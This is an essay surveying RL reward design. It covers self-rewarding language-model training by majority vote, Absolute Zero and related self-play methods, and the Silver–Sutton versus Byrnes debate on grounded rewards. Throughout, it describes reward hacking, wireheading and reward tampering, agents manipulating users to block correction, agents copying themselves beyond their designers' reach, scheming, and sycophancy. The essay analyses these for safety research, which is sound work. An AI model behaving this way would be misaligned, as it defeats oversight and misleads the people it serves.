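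The reward suddenly rose as accuracy fell. Shafayat and colleagues read the model's output and found essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. If a model answers 1 to every question, all its attempts agree, so the vote gives it the full reward every time, just as it would if every answer were correct.

Accuracy did not collapse this way when they trained on only the 30 AIME questions from 2024. They think the model quickly settled on one answer to each question, after which all its attempts earned the same reward and training no longer changed the model. With thousands of questions, the model keeps meeting new ones on which it can earn reward by agreeing with itself, and it can do that easily by giving every question the same answer. This probably also explains why Zuo and colleagues, who trained on small test sets, mostly saw steady improvement.

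Training can also go wrong on a single question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer 35% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and other wrong answers the remaining 25%. The 40% answer usually wins the vote, so training makes it more common, later votes become more lopsided, and the right answer gradually disappears.

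Taking more attempts makes this worse. In the example, the right answer wins the vote about 30% of the time with 64 attempts, but only about 3% of the time with 1,000. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes chance effects in a limited sample from bias in the model's answers. The researchers conclude that the bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision, and their method deals only with the chance effects.

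Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies.

- They stopped training in time. Correct answers to 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, were enough to show when the model had peaked.
- They took the votes from the original model and kept them fixed. Answering 1 to everything then earns a reward only where the original vote was 1. Training was much more stable and worked about as well.
- They trained only on the easiest third of DAPO. The model kept improving over three passes and came close to the results of training on the whole collection with correct answers. This worked even when they used the size of the majority to decide which problems were easy, which requires no answers.

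*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting a majority answer only when the majority is large, and also marking some answers as wrong. These precautions are sensible but work best on questions the model can already mostly answer. Early stopping also reintroduces human answers to check the model, though far fewer than training would need.

### Absolute Zero

A Python interpreter is a more independent grader, because the result of running a program doesn't depend on the model's confidence. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one to grade tasks that a single model both proposed and solved.

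Each task is built from a program, an input and an output. For example, a program that squares a number and adds 1 turns an input of 3 into an output of 10. This program can yield three types of task.

| Type | What the solver sees | What it must supply | How Python checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input 3 | The output | Compares the answer with 10 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 10 | An input | Runs the program on the answer, so 3 and −3 both pass |
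| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | The program | Runs the new program on all the inputs, including hidden ones |

Training repeats the following steps.

1. The proposer reads a few earlier tasks and writes a program and an input, with instructions to make them different. For an induction task, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
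2. Python runs the program twice. The system discards any program that crashes, returns nothing, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise the output goes into the answer key.
3. The solver attempts the task several times, and its solve rate determines the proposer's reward.
4. Python checks the solver's answers. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1.
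5. The algorithm updates the model on both roles, and valid tasks join the store of examples.

Python computes the answer to each task, so a model can propose tasks that it can't yet solve. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the system could have started without it.

They compared the result with models trained on problems collected by people. All of these models were based on Qwen2.5-7B, though not always the same version of it.

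| Model | Collected problems | Coding | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before training | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| ORZ | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

Absolute Zero had the best average and was narrowly ahead on coding. Practice on small Python puzzles raised its maths score by 15 points, but models trained on maths problems still did better at maths. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training on collected problems raised the average from 16.0 to 20.5, slightly more than Absolute Zero, which raised it to 19.2.

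The method depends heavily on what the model already knows. A coding model with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points, one with 7 billion gained about 10, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. The 7-billion model in the table could already solve 80.5% of HumanEval+, a standard coding test, before it had set itself any tasks. "Zero data" refers only to the exercises, since the model had already learned to program from human-written text and code.

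### What makes an exercise worth setting

The proposer's reward in Absolute Zero depends on the solve rate $s$:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts. A task it solves once earns the proposer 0.875, one it solves four times earns 0.5, and one it solves seven times earns 0.125. A task it always or never solves earns nothing. Unlike POET's fixed score limits, this reward adjusts as the solver improves.

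The formula seems to favour tasks that are almost impossible, but these often earn nothing because all eight attempts fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the proposer's average reward over $n$ attempts is

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, the average reward is highest, at 0.65, when $p$ is about 0.26. With 64 attempts, the best $p$ falls to about 0.06. Measuring the solve rate more precisely therefore encourages the proposer to set harder tasks.

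The solve rate doesn't show why the solver fails. Suppose the proposer writes a program that scrambles a number through a long series of multiplications and returns 0, 1, 2 or 3. A solver that can't follow the arithmetic has to guess, and is right about a quarter of the time. The program is deterministic, so it passes the check for consistent output, and the proposer receives almost the highest average reward available. If the arithmetic remains too hard, the solver learns nothing however long it practises. Agents rewarded for curiosity have a similar problem with a television showing random noise, which keeps rewarding them even though they can't learn to predict it.

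*CompassPlay* (2026) introduces a reward based on what a task would teach. The gradient of a model's error on a problem is a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how changing each weight would change the error. Training moves the weights the opposite way. Let $g$ be the gradient for a proposed task and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the average gradient for some reference problems that people care about. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the task then reduces the error $L_{\text{ref}}$ on the reference problems by about

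$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx \eta\, g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$$

The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$r_{\cos} = \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g \rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

Suppose a model has two weights and $g_{\text{ref}} = (3, 4)$. A task with gradient $(6, 8)$ gets a reward of 1 because its gradient points in the same direction as $g_{\text{ref}}$. A task with gradient $(4, -3)$ gets 0 because its gradient is at a right angle to $g_{\text{ref}}$, so practising it wouldn't help with the reference problems. The difficulty reward would score both tasks equally if they had the same solve rate. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients stops the proposer from gaining reward just by finding tasks with large gradients.

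For the main experiment, the researchers took 32 maths problems with solutions from an existing collection and never showed them to the proposer. The solver still practised only on Python tasks.

| How they rewarded the proposer | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| No reward, only the solver's objective | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| 1 minus the solve rate | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Gradient alignment | 58.4 | 50.4 |

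Most of the improvement came without any reward for the proposer. The difficulty reward added about 2 points on coding and nothing on maths. Gradient alignment did better on both, but the maths result isn't very reliable. Its standard deviation across the three runs was 2.9 points, more than its lead over the difficulty reward, and the version with no proposer reward ran only once.

The proposer also learned to exploit the new reward in a second experiment, where the model proposed and proved theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The proposer was shown a theorem that the solver had already proved, and that proof served as the reference. The easiest way to match the reference was to propose the same theorem with the names changed. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near copies. The researchers suppressed the copying by multiplying the reward by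 a measure of how much the new theorem differed from the old one. With that change, the method proved as many target theorems as training with the difficulty reward had in 150 iterations, using 40% less computing time, though the researchers again ran each method only once.

### Exploring before setting a task

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) lets the proposer explore before it sets a task, because in a house or a set of phone apps it can't know which tasks are possible until it has looked around. A proposer that writes Python programs doesn't need to explore first.

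In a simulated kitchen, for example, the proposer might look in the cupboards, find an apple and state a plan to put a clean apple in the fridge. It then carries out the plan itself. It declares a subtask complete after picking up the apple and again after washing it, and each time the system saves the changes to the kitchen so far. When the proposer finishes, the system saves the final state and the proposer writes the task description. The task must be possible because the proposer has already reached the final state.

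The solver starts in the original kitchen with only the description. It earns a reward of 1 if the kitchen ends in the saved final state, and otherwise the fraction of subtasks it completed. Suppose eight attempts at a task with three subtasks all fail, but four complete one subtask and four complete two. Their rewards are 1/3 and 2/3, which give advantages of −1 and +1, whereas the model would learn nothing from these attempts if they were graded only pass or fail. In AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for tasks such as payments and to-do lists, the share of attempts that earned nothing ended near 22%, compared with 39% without credit for subtasks.

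This partial credit isn't potential-based, so the shaping theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. The solver keeps credit for subtasks that it later undoes, so an attempt that completes every subtask and then spoils the result still earns 1.

The proposer's reward for difficulty is $1 - |2s - 1|$, where $s$ is the solver's success rate, so it is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. The proposer also receives small bonuses for declaring subtasks and for using different kinds of action. These bonuses could encourage it to pad tasks with pointless steps, so Liu and colleagues measured the share of steps in AppWorld that contributed to the final result. This share was higher with subtasks than without them.

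The paper compares Explorer-Zero with two earlier forms of self-play. In R-Zero, a proposer learns to set tasks, but the grade comes from a vote among the solver's attempts. In Self-Challenging, a fixed model writes tasks along with programs to check them. The figures are success rates in percent. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld are text simulations, the first of a household and the second of a set of science tasks.

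| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Human-written tasks still worked better than self-set ones in all three environments, though in AppWorld the difference was only 3 points. Using both worked best, and in ScienceWorld the result was nearly 14 points higher than with human-written tasks alone. Some of that gain may come from the extra training, since the model did 200 steps of self-play before training on the human-written tasks. Even so, self-play looks more useful here as preparation for human-written tasks than as a replacement for them.

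Liu and colleagues also tested a proposer that wrote tasks without exploring and used a vote to decide the correct final state. On ScienceWorld, the resulting agent succeeded 4.8% of the time, less often than the untrained model. Letting the proposer explore and demonstrate each task raised the success rate to 24.7%, and adding subtasks raised it to 42.9%.

### Repairing software

Software projects seem well suited to self-play because they often come with tests. A proposer could insert bugs, as the SWE-smith pipeline does, and learn from a solver's attempts to repair them which bugs were worth inserting.

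The repository systems that Yang and colleagues describe automate grading but not task-setting. SWE-RL rewards a repair for resembling a stored reference fix, so a correct repair that looks different can score badly. Kimi-Dev rewards code edits that run successfully, which allows for different solutions but makes the reward only as good as the tests. Another method, CURE, improves code and tests together, which reduces the need for human-written tests. But if the code and tests reflect the same misunderstanding of what the software should do, incorrect code can pass.

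### Five levels of supervision

Yang and colleagues sort training methods into five levels according to what people have to keep supplying while a model learns.

| Level | Where rewards and tasks come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | People provide an answer or judgement for each task | DeepSeek-R1's maths answer keys |
| L1 | A reusable judge applies human standards to many answers | InstructGPT's reward model |
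| L2 | Rewards come from the model, stored references or the environment, but the tasks mostly come from outside | Majority votes and certainty rewards |
| L3 | The system also generates or selects tasks or environments as it learns, within goals and limits that people set | Absolute Zero |
| L4 | Rewards, tasks and the model develop together, while people set the overall intent and safety limits and carry out audits | An ideal |

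The survey puts Absolute Zero among systems moving from L3 towards L4, but notes that its environment stays fixed. CompassPlay and Explorer-Zero appeared after the survey and would also fit at L3, since both generate tasks in environments that people built. CompassPlay combines L3 with L0, because the proposer's reward in its coding experiments relies on 32 problems with supplied solutions, which count as L0.

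A higher level isn't necessarily better. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept training against answer keys for 10,400 steps, while Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked within about 600 steps of voting on DAPO, even though both made 512 attempts per step. The comparison is rough because the models and problems differed, but it suggests that an answer key can help a lot.

The levels also leave out what people supplied before training began, including the text each model had learned from, the Python interpreter and the simulated worlds. Liu and colleagues note that AppWorld's creators reported that generating its data took five months of human work.

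Researchers also wrote the proposer's objective and had to revise it when they noticed the copied theorems. They judged all these systems on problems and tasks that people had designed, including the maths tests that revealed the collapse of majority voting while the model's own reward was close to its maximum.

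## The dispute over who should set an agent's rewards, 2011 to 2026

Even at the top of Yang and colleagues' scale, where a model's rewards and tasks develop along with it, people still set the overall intent. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton accept this, but they want people to do far less of the judging within that intent. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that agents should learn mainly from what happens when they act in the world.

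### Tasting the cake

Silver and Sutton object to what they call "human prejudgement". When a company trains a language model on human ratings, an expert judges the model's advice before anyone has followed it. Suppose an assistant suggests two cake recipes and a professional baker prefers the more familiar one. Even if the other recipe would have made a better cake, training pushes the assistant away from it, and nobody finds out. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that its judges underrate.

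Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. For example, a user can bake a cake and report whether it was tasty. The report is still a human opinion, but it is an opinion of the result. Other grounded rewards require no opinion, such as a resting heart rate, a company's profit or the strength of a new material in a simulator.

One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs that people had written, generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof checker is an unusually good source of reward, though, because it responds at once and is almost never wrong. They also suggest rewarding a science agent according to the level of carbon dioxide in the air. That level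 changes slowly and depends on what everyone else does, so it would be hard to tell which of the agent's actions had helped.

Prejudgement also has an advantage when mistakes are dangerous. A doctor can reject a bad prescription before a patient takes it, while a reward based on the patient's health comes too late to prevent harm.

### A user above the measurements

No single measurement would suit a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton sketch a two-level scheme. A neural network computes the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. It might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked if the user asks for help getting fitter, or use exam results if the user asks for help with Spanish. The network is then adjusted according to the user's satisfaction.

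In a simple version, the reward is a weighted sum of measurements $x_i$. On the lower level, the agent learns a policy $\pi_w$ that maximises its return from

$$r_w = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

On the upper level, the system looks for the weights $w$ that lead to the highest user satisfaction $U$:

$$\max_w \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(\pi_w)\,\right]$$

Suppose a fitness assistant can recommend one of two routines. The table scores each routine by how much it improves on the user's usual week. The weights are for steps, heart rate and sleep, in that order.

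| Routine | Steps | Heart rate | Sleep | Reward with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Reward with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night runs | +4 | +2 | −3 | 2.7 | −0.1 |
| Morning walks | +1 | +1 | +2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

With the first set of weights, the assistant recommends late-night runs. After a few weeks the user reports feeling exhausted, so the system moves weight from steps to sleep and the assistant switches to morning walks. The user didn't have to assess either routine in advance or write a reward function. As Silver and Sutton put it, a small amount of human data can direct a large amount of autonomous learning.

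This closely resembles the search for optimal rewards, with the user's satisfaction as the fitness function. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton similarly describe human feedback as the agent's overall objective and the measured reward as an intrinsic reward that serves it.

Silver and Sutton also think the scheme would make agents safer, because people could correct a bad reward. If people began to worry about an agent that maximised paperclips, their concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for each other when somebody games the system. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

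Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, trains agents purely from an environment, with no human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Sequoia is an investor in the company, so its account is not neutral. This approach would remove even the human-written text that Absolute Zero relied on.

### Why Mathewson expects people to stay

Mathewson forecasts that rewards "will continue to come from humans, as they always have", but he wants researchers to stop writing them by hand. He borrows his argument from Sutton, whose 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* warned that building human ideas about thinking into machines doesn't work in the long run.

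Mathewson wants better ways to turn people's judgement into a reward. Researchers could ask people to name the states an agent should reach, describe what it did in a recording, or say what they would expect an intelligent agent to do. They could also use material people have already made. He describes a system that learned from YouTube videos and their transcripts to score how well a 16-frame clip matches a written goal, and then used that score as a reward.

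His case rests on who decides what counts as success. He can imagine agents rewarding each other or designing each other's reward functions, and he thinks evolution could also produce rewards over a very long time. But people would still judge whether the resulting behaviour was intelligent, meaningful or interesting. When colleagues ask him whether rewards will always come from humans, he answers "perhaps, but not necessarily", and adds that human opinion probably matters while humans are around.

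That answer is more careful than the forecast and easier to defend. People can judge an agent's behaviour without supplying its reward, as Singh and colleagues did when they searched for reward functions.

All three want to stop coding rewards by hand, and all put human judgement at the top, so they disagree less than their slogans suggest. They differ mostly over how much measurements can do under that judgement. Mathewson also asks whose judgement should count, a question that user feedback leaves open. The people who design a reward are often not the people it affects. The fitness assistant's user might be delighted with late-night runs, but the neighbours woken by them have no way to send feedback.

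### An agent that plans around its user

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of reinforcement learning agents full-time, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful agents will probably learn this way, but he thinks their reward scheme would make such agents extremely dangerous. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), he points out that a sufficiently capable agent might get the best fitness measurements by forcing its user to exercise forever under threat of death. If the designer adds a penalty for signs of distress, the agent looks for the next-best strategy the penalty doesn't cover.

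Byrnes interprets the upper level as something like two big buttons, "good" and "bad", that adjust the weights on perhaps 100 measurements. He replies that choosing the weights cleverly doesn't help if a powerful agent would do terrible things under every possible set of them.

Byrnes agrees that, today, people can notice bad behaviour and fix the reward. Somebody who saw the CoastRunners boat going in circles could add rewards for following the course. He expects such repairs to keep working for quite a while and to produce impressive and profitable systems. They stop working when an agent plans well enough to foresee being corrected and work around it. Such an agent might behave well until it had copied itself somewhere its designers couldn't reach.

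In the fitness example, switching from runs to walks loses the assistant 1.6 points a week by the original weights. If it plans with those weights and predicts that complaints will change them, it has a reason to prevent complaints. It could tell the user that exhaustion is normal in the first few months. The user would then report being satisfied, and the weights would never be corrected.

Feedback can also go wrong without any planning. When GPT-4o began flattering people, OpenAI partly blamed a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings.

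User feedback is therefore only a partial answer to Byrnes. It works if the user can recognise the harm in time to undo it and the agent can't influence what the user reports. A fitness app probably meets those conditions most of the time. An agent that runs a company for several years might not, and Silver and Sutton hope for such long-term agents. Byrnes notes that a reward covering only the next hour would reduce the danger, but it would also remove the incentive to plan for the long term. Other researchers at DeepMind have studied a method called MONA, which discourages agents from making long plans that people don't understand.

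Byrnes limits his argument to agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. He thinks today's language models are mostly as kind as they seem, because they learned how to behave from human text. He relies on examples, and on his claim that nobody has yet written down a reward function that would be safe for a superintelligent agent. That claim seems a fair challenge to anyone who plans to build such an agent, but he hasn't proved that every reward of the kind Silver and Sutton propose is dangerous, or that the agent would turn against its user.

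### Wireheading and reward tampering

An agent that talks its user out of complaining has gained some control over its own reward. Researchers call the extreme case wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. They argued that an ideal reinforcement learning agent would use the box to give itself the highest possible reward. An agent with a fixed goal would make itself see the goal achieved, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions would make its observations easy to predict. An agent that sought knowledge would have little use for the box, because invented observations teach it nothing about the world.

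*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2021) distinguished several places where an agent could interfere. The fitness assistant would have at least three such places.

| What the agent interferes with | Example |
|---|---|
| The reward function | It edits the code so that every routine scores 1,000 |
| The measurements | It gets the user to strap the step counter to a dog |
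| The feedback | It persuades the user that exhaustion is a good sign |

One remedy is to have the agent evaluate every plan with its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by editing the code, because the current function measures steps, heart rate and sleep, and the edit improves none of them. But the agent may also resist changes its user wants, for the same reason the fitness assistant had an incentive to prevent complaints.

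Everitt and colleagues therefore also considered agents that plan as if their reward function will never change. Such agents have no reason to seek or prevent a change, but they plan badly in some cases. For example, an agent might start the user on a six-month running programme that it will abandon when its reward function changes in March. This approach also doesn't solve the problem of the dog, whose steps count under the current reward function too.

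### Does an agent want its reward?

Ring and Orseau's ideal agent pursues reward by definition. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that a trained neural network needn't do so. Many algorithms, including those that train language models, adjust the network's weights $\theta$ roughly like this:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

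The reward enters only through the advantage $A$, which makes the action $a$ more or less likely. It strengthens or weakens whatever computations were active in the network when the agent acted. The network may never represent the reward, let alone have it as a goal.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each bottle it recycles and would get 100 for hacking the counter. If it tries the hack once in ten million attempts on average, and training lasts a million attempts, there is about a 90% chance that it never tries the hack. In that case, the reward of 100 has no effect on its weights, and the robot learns to recycle bottles even though hacking would bring a higher reward.

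A well-known experiment supports part of this. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, an agent earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run to the right. The reward didn't determine what the agent would pursue, but the experiment doesn't show that agents never learn to pursue reward.

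The argument is also much weaker for an agent that plans. If the robot can predict the reward for actions it has never tried, it may find the hack by planning, even if it was unlikely to find it by chance. Before a language model is trained on rewards, it may already have learned from text roughly what a grader is.

Byrnes is writing about planning agents, but he still accepts much of Turner's picture. He thinks a planning agent would usually judge its plans with a learned value function, which tracks things that came just before past rewards. If somebody rewards the agent by pressing a red button, it will probably come to want the button pressed, and may seize the button if it can. It won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short the button's wire, even if it understands the wiring perfectly. Byrnes compares this to a person who knows how cocaine works and doesn't want to take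 it. If the agent shorted the wire once, its value function would change and it would want to do it again.

A commenter on his post objected that this balance is delicate. A stupid agent might be content with a video of the button, a slightly smarter one would want the real button, and one smarter still might move on to the wire. Byrnes answered that an agent that keeps learning would soon find out the video brings no reward. He doesn't think understanding the wire would be enough to make an agent value it.

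Even if Turner is right, an agent that doesn't want its reward wants something else. That other goal may be just as bad, and the agent may try to protect it. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. Byrnes describes this as people editing their own reward function to agree with what they already value. Most people approve of this, but a designer wouldn't approve of an agent editing its reward function to protect a mistaken goal.

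Recent language models provide evidence on both sides. When users caught OpenAI's o3 lying and cheating, many called it reward hacking. Byrnes, in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, objected that a model in ordinary use receives no reward, and that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether o3 had been rewarded for cheating in training. If it had, the cheating continued after the reward stopped, which is roughly what Turner would predict. But METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents which attacked another company's systems during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their scorer worked. That could reflect a desire for a high score, or a habit of studying graders that training had strengthened.

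One way to tell these apart is to change what a model believes about its reward. Suppose two copies of a model have had the same training, but one believes the grader rewards short answers and the other believes it rewards long ones. If each copy changes its answers to match its belief, the model is pursuing reward, whereas if it is acting out of habit, both copies should answer in much the same way. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research use contrasting beliefs to measure how far models seek reward.

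Some researchers assume that training will produce motives to cheat, and want to influence which ones. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes preparing a model before reinforcement learning so that any cheating comes from a less dangerous motive. Developers might then satisfy that motive once the model is in use, to give it less reason to cheat. The proposal would be unnecessary if a reward function fully determined a model's motives.

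### What the brain rewards

Byrnes has since called for research on the reward function itself. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), he says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically gives the reward function a few paragraphs and spends the rest on how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change to the reward can change everything the agent does. For example, AlphaZero would become superhumanly good at losing if it earned −1 for winning and +1 for losing.

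He asks readers to compare a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. They are the same penalty, even though the first sounds much better, because the reward function can only respond to lies it detects. Suppose a lie gains the agent 1 point and a detected lie loses it 10. The agent then gains on average by lying whenever the chance of detection is below 10%. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers that threshold to 1%, which makes the agent more careful but not honest.

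Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he puts both rewards for outcomes and rewards learned from human ratings in this category. If he is right, replacing human ratings with grounded measurements wouldn't prevent scheming. A curiosity reward is one of the few exceptions in the field, since it depends on what the agent can predict.

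He looks to the human brain for others. In his view, people also learn by reinforcement, from innate drives such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry, yet many are kind and honest when nobody is watching. He infers that something in the brain's reward system must make kindness feel good in itself.

*Reward Function Design* hypothesizes that the brain rewards thoughts as well as events. If you realise an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment, you feel good then, although nothing has happened outside your head. People also get a small reward from imagining that a friend they admire can see them behaving well, and they feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering.

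Byrnes uses the fear of spiders to explain how this could work. Evolution can build in an alarm at the sight of a big spider, but not a detector for knowing that one is nearby. Yet people who know a spider is nearby stay afraid when they close their eyes. Byrnes thinks this is because the thought of a hidden spider resembles the sight of one closely enough to set off the same alarm. An artificial version would need a reward function that takes some of the agent's thoughts as input.

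The existence of kind people is decent evidence that such a reward function is possible, but weaker evidence that copying the brain would be safe, because the same drives can also make people unkind. Byrnes gives the example of a man who mocks a stranger's jeans and enjoys imagining his friends' approval. He also says his account of the brain needs far more experimental support, and that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain uses reinforcement learning in any narrow sense. An artificial agent might also learn to have thoughts that its reward function misclassifies, just as language models have learned to write answers that fool a judge.

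In a reply to a reader, Byrnes said that the new field should include curiosity, shaping and inverse reinforcement learning as well as the study of brains.

### Serving an aim and choosing one

People who argue about whether agents should set their own rewards often mean different things by "set their own rewards". An agent that has to prove theorems might set itself easier theorems for practice, reward itself for surprising results and rewrite its reward function every week. As long as an independent proof checker counts the theorems it proves, the agent is only generating training signals for an aim that somebody else fixed, and a bad signal will lower the count. The same is true of Absolute Zero and the rewards found by search.

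But if the agent decides that theorems aren't worth proving and that it would rather acquire computers, the count of theorems can't correct it, because the agent no longer cares about the count.

The fitness assistant is somewhere in between. Its user chose the aim, but "fitness" is vague, and the system decides how much weight to give steps and sleep. Many small decisions like this can add up to a new aim. Suppose a system replaces its measure of success 20 times, and each new measure correlates 0.95 with the one before. If the errors are unrelated, the last measure correlates only 0.36 with the first. This drift can't happen if the system has to check every new measure against the original one. Models that graded themselves by majority vote had no such check, and their rewards rose while their accuracy collapsed.

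Byrnes has considered letting AI systems choose their own aims, which he calls a "cop-out option". Programmers would give an AI social and moral drives that resemble good human ones, then accept whatever it came to want after learning and reflection. He points out that people already do this with their children, since nobody knows what the next generation will decide to value.

A reader replied that handing the future to the next generation has been tolerable only because later generations could repair its mistakes, whereas a powerful AI could make mistakes that nobody can undo. Byrnes agreed that the plan would risk everything on a single irreversible step, and defended it only as possibly the least bad option. Even under this plan, people would choose the AI's initial drives. Byrnes sees one advantage over raising children, in that a programmer could in principle reduce an AI's desire for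 status.
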